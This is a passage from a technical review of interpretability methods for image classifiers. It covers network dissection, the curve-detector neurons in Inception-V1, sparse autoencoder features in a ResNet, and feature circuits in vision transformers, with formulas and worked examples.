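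These experiments strongly support the claim that changing the units changes the classification, but the units' names need separate support. The names come from network dissection, which compares the region of a picture where a unit is active with the region where people see a concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that a match between these regions does not show that the unit plays the concept's role in the network. It adds that even in the best published examples the regions overlap by at most 30%, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the regions are equal in size, a 30% overlap means that about 46% of each lies inside the other.

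The ski-resort result answers only part of this objection, because Bau and colleagues chose those units for their importance to the class, not for their labels. A harder test would be to choose units by label and predict which class the network will recognise less accurately without them. The objector expects such predictions to do poorly, and thinks that removing all 37 "airplane" units from one network would probably have little effect on how well it recognises airplanes.

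### The curve detectors

The most thorough attempt to establish what a group of units responds to concerns ten neurons in an early layer of Inception-V1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) then studies how the neurons behave, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) examines how the network builds them.

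| Evidence | Result | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | The search produces curves every time, even with a diversity term | Curves are enough to activate the neurons strongly |
| Photographs at many activation levels | Strong activations go with clear curves, weaker ones with flat or tilted curves | The description also holds below the maximum |
| Drawn curves | Each neuron responds near one orientation, largely regardless of colour and brightness | The response does not depend on the objects that usually contain curves |
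| Rotated photographs | As one neuron's activation falls, the next one's rises | The neurons detect the same shape at different angles |
| Weights leading in | Positive weights from earlier curve detectors lie along the shape of a curve | The wiring explains the response and suggests no second major cause |
| Weights leading out | Later detectors of circles, spirals and 3D shapes use the neurons | The rest of the network treats their output as information about curves |
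| Hand-built replacement | Artificial neurons with hand-set weights respond to drawn curves much as the originals do | The researchers' account is detailed enough to rebuild the behaviour |

Each line of evidence makes up for weaknesses in the others. Many of the photographs that most activate neuron 3b:379 show clocks, so the photographs alone could suggest that it detects clocks. But simple drawings of curves, which have no hands or numerals, raised its activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Drawings can't show how the neuron behaves on ordinary photographs, so the researchers also needed the dataset.

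Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated pictures. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves, but they were very rare, and most of the neuron's non-zero activations were weak. To measure how much each category contributed overall, the researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. An activation of 500 on 1% of pictures thus counts as much as an activation of 50 on 10%. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the weighted total.

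Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45% to labelling mistakes and to noisy pictures that activate the neuron by accident. By visualising which earlier neurons had contributed to the activation, they found subtle curves in many of the "unrelated" pictures. This is plausible, but those earlier neurons mostly detect lines and curves themselves, so a visualisation of them might look like a curve even if the neuron had responded to stray texture. The drawings also showed that barely visible changes can shift the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is a good but imprecise description of these neurons.

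The hand-built version provides evidence of understanding that observation alone cannot. Someone can correctly predict when a unit will be active without knowing how it works, but to set the weights by hand they have to understand the mechanism, or at least one that works. The published comparison uses drawn curves, so it is less informative about photographs, where the many small weights that the researchers did not understand may matter more.

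None of the seven arguments involves a class score. The curve studies give unusually strong evidence of what the units respond to, and they trace the effect a layer or so further on, but they do not explain why the network gave any photograph its label. The researchers also spent months on the curve neurons instead of the week they had expected, although they say they understood the basics at first glance. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic thinks a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce.

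### Features from sparse autoencoders

The curve neurons did not cover every angle equally well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found additional curve detectors that fill some of the gaps, by looking at combinations of neurons instead of single ones. It used a sparse autoencoder, which resembles the autoencoders of Harradon and colleagues but usually has far more variables. A common version turns a layer's activations x into features z and then reconstructs x from them:

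z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, for example, (0.1, 3, 0.4, 2.5) becomes (0, 3, 0, 2.5). Training adjusts the two weight matrices and b until x̂ is close to x. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to have a narrower meaning than a neuron. The method also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

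*SALVE* (Flovik, December 2025) applied this idea to particular decisions. The classifier was a ResNet-18 that sorts pictures into ten classes, and the autoencoder took its input from the last layer before the class scores. Activation maximisation for one feature produced images of objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. A heat map then showed which part of a given photograph activated each feature, which helps with cases like the zebra behind the fence.

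To test a feature's influence, Flovik changed the weights between the last layer and the class scores:

new weight = w_j × max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

Here c_j is how strongly the feature contributes to neuron j, and α sets the strength of the suppression. One test picture contained both a church and a golf ball, and the network labelled it "church". Suppressing the church feature changed the label to "golf ball", and so did strengthening the golf-ball feature. On the test set, suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other classes.

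This single-picture example does not fully carry out the argument, because the intervention does more than switch off a feature. If c_j is 0.5 and α is 2, the new weight is zero, and the class scores lose everything neuron j was passing on, including what came from other features. The near-zero accuracy is also weak evidence for the feature's name, because Flovik got a similar result with an adaptation of ROME, an editing method that uses one example picture and no features. In a layer so close to the output, where one feature dominates each class, explaining a "church" classification by an active church feature comes close to repeating the label.

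One feature responded to tower-like shapes, both on churches and on old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, probably because churches have other recognisable features, such as stained glass. Someone who knew only that the tower feature was active on a photograph of a church could easily have overestimated its importance to the classification.

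Flovik also calculates, for each photograph, how much suppression it takes to bring the evidence for a class down to zero. If z is the class score without its bias, a simple estimate is

α_crit ≈ z / Σ |c_j| w_j x_j

With weights (1, 1), activations (3, 1) and contributions (0.5, 0.1), the estimate is 4/1.6 = 2.5. The exact answer is 10, because the first weight reaches zero at α = 2 and stays there, while the second shrinks more slowly. The estimate worked reasonably well for the ResNet but was much too low for a vision transformer, so Flovik also solves the equation numerically.

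*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), from September 2025, follows features through all the layers of a network. The researchers first labelled about 6,600 features in three vision transformers by hand. They then estimated how much an earlier feature u affects a class score m through a later feature d:

effect of u through d ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

where u′ is the median activation of u. If the slopes are 2 and 0.5 and u is 3 above its median, the estimated effect is 3. Starting from the last layer, they kept the few features with the largest effects, and repeated this backwards to obtain a circuit. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit began with features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6, features for round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9.

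The formula estimates an effect along a named route, as step 3 of the stripes check does, but it replaces u with a typical value rather than the value u would have if someone recoloured the apple. The researchers tested the circuits on 1,500 photographs. In the standard vision transformer, the selected features recovered 94.1% of the class score, averaged over circuits of different sizes, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. The evidence for the links between features is weaker. Ablating a circuit's features in one layer reduced its later features by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits.

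They also used the circuits to find and remove misleading features. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and the circuit for one photograph of a freight car included a graffiti feature along with features for containers and wheels. They picked one misleading feature for each of seven classes, ablated it, and tested the network on pictures that contained the feature but not the class, such as graffiti without a freight car. The chance that a real member of the class scored higher than such a picture rose from 85.4% to 90.4%, compared with 91.7% for a method that analyses all the training pictures of each class. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

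This test connects the feature's name to something in the picture, which an ablation alone can't do. If the "graffiti" feature had responded to rust instead, removing it should not have helped much with pictures of graffiti. The result is an average over many photographs, so the label given to a particular freight car may still depend on its wheels. The people reading the circuits also knew what to look for, because earlier researchers had reported misleading features in all seven classes.
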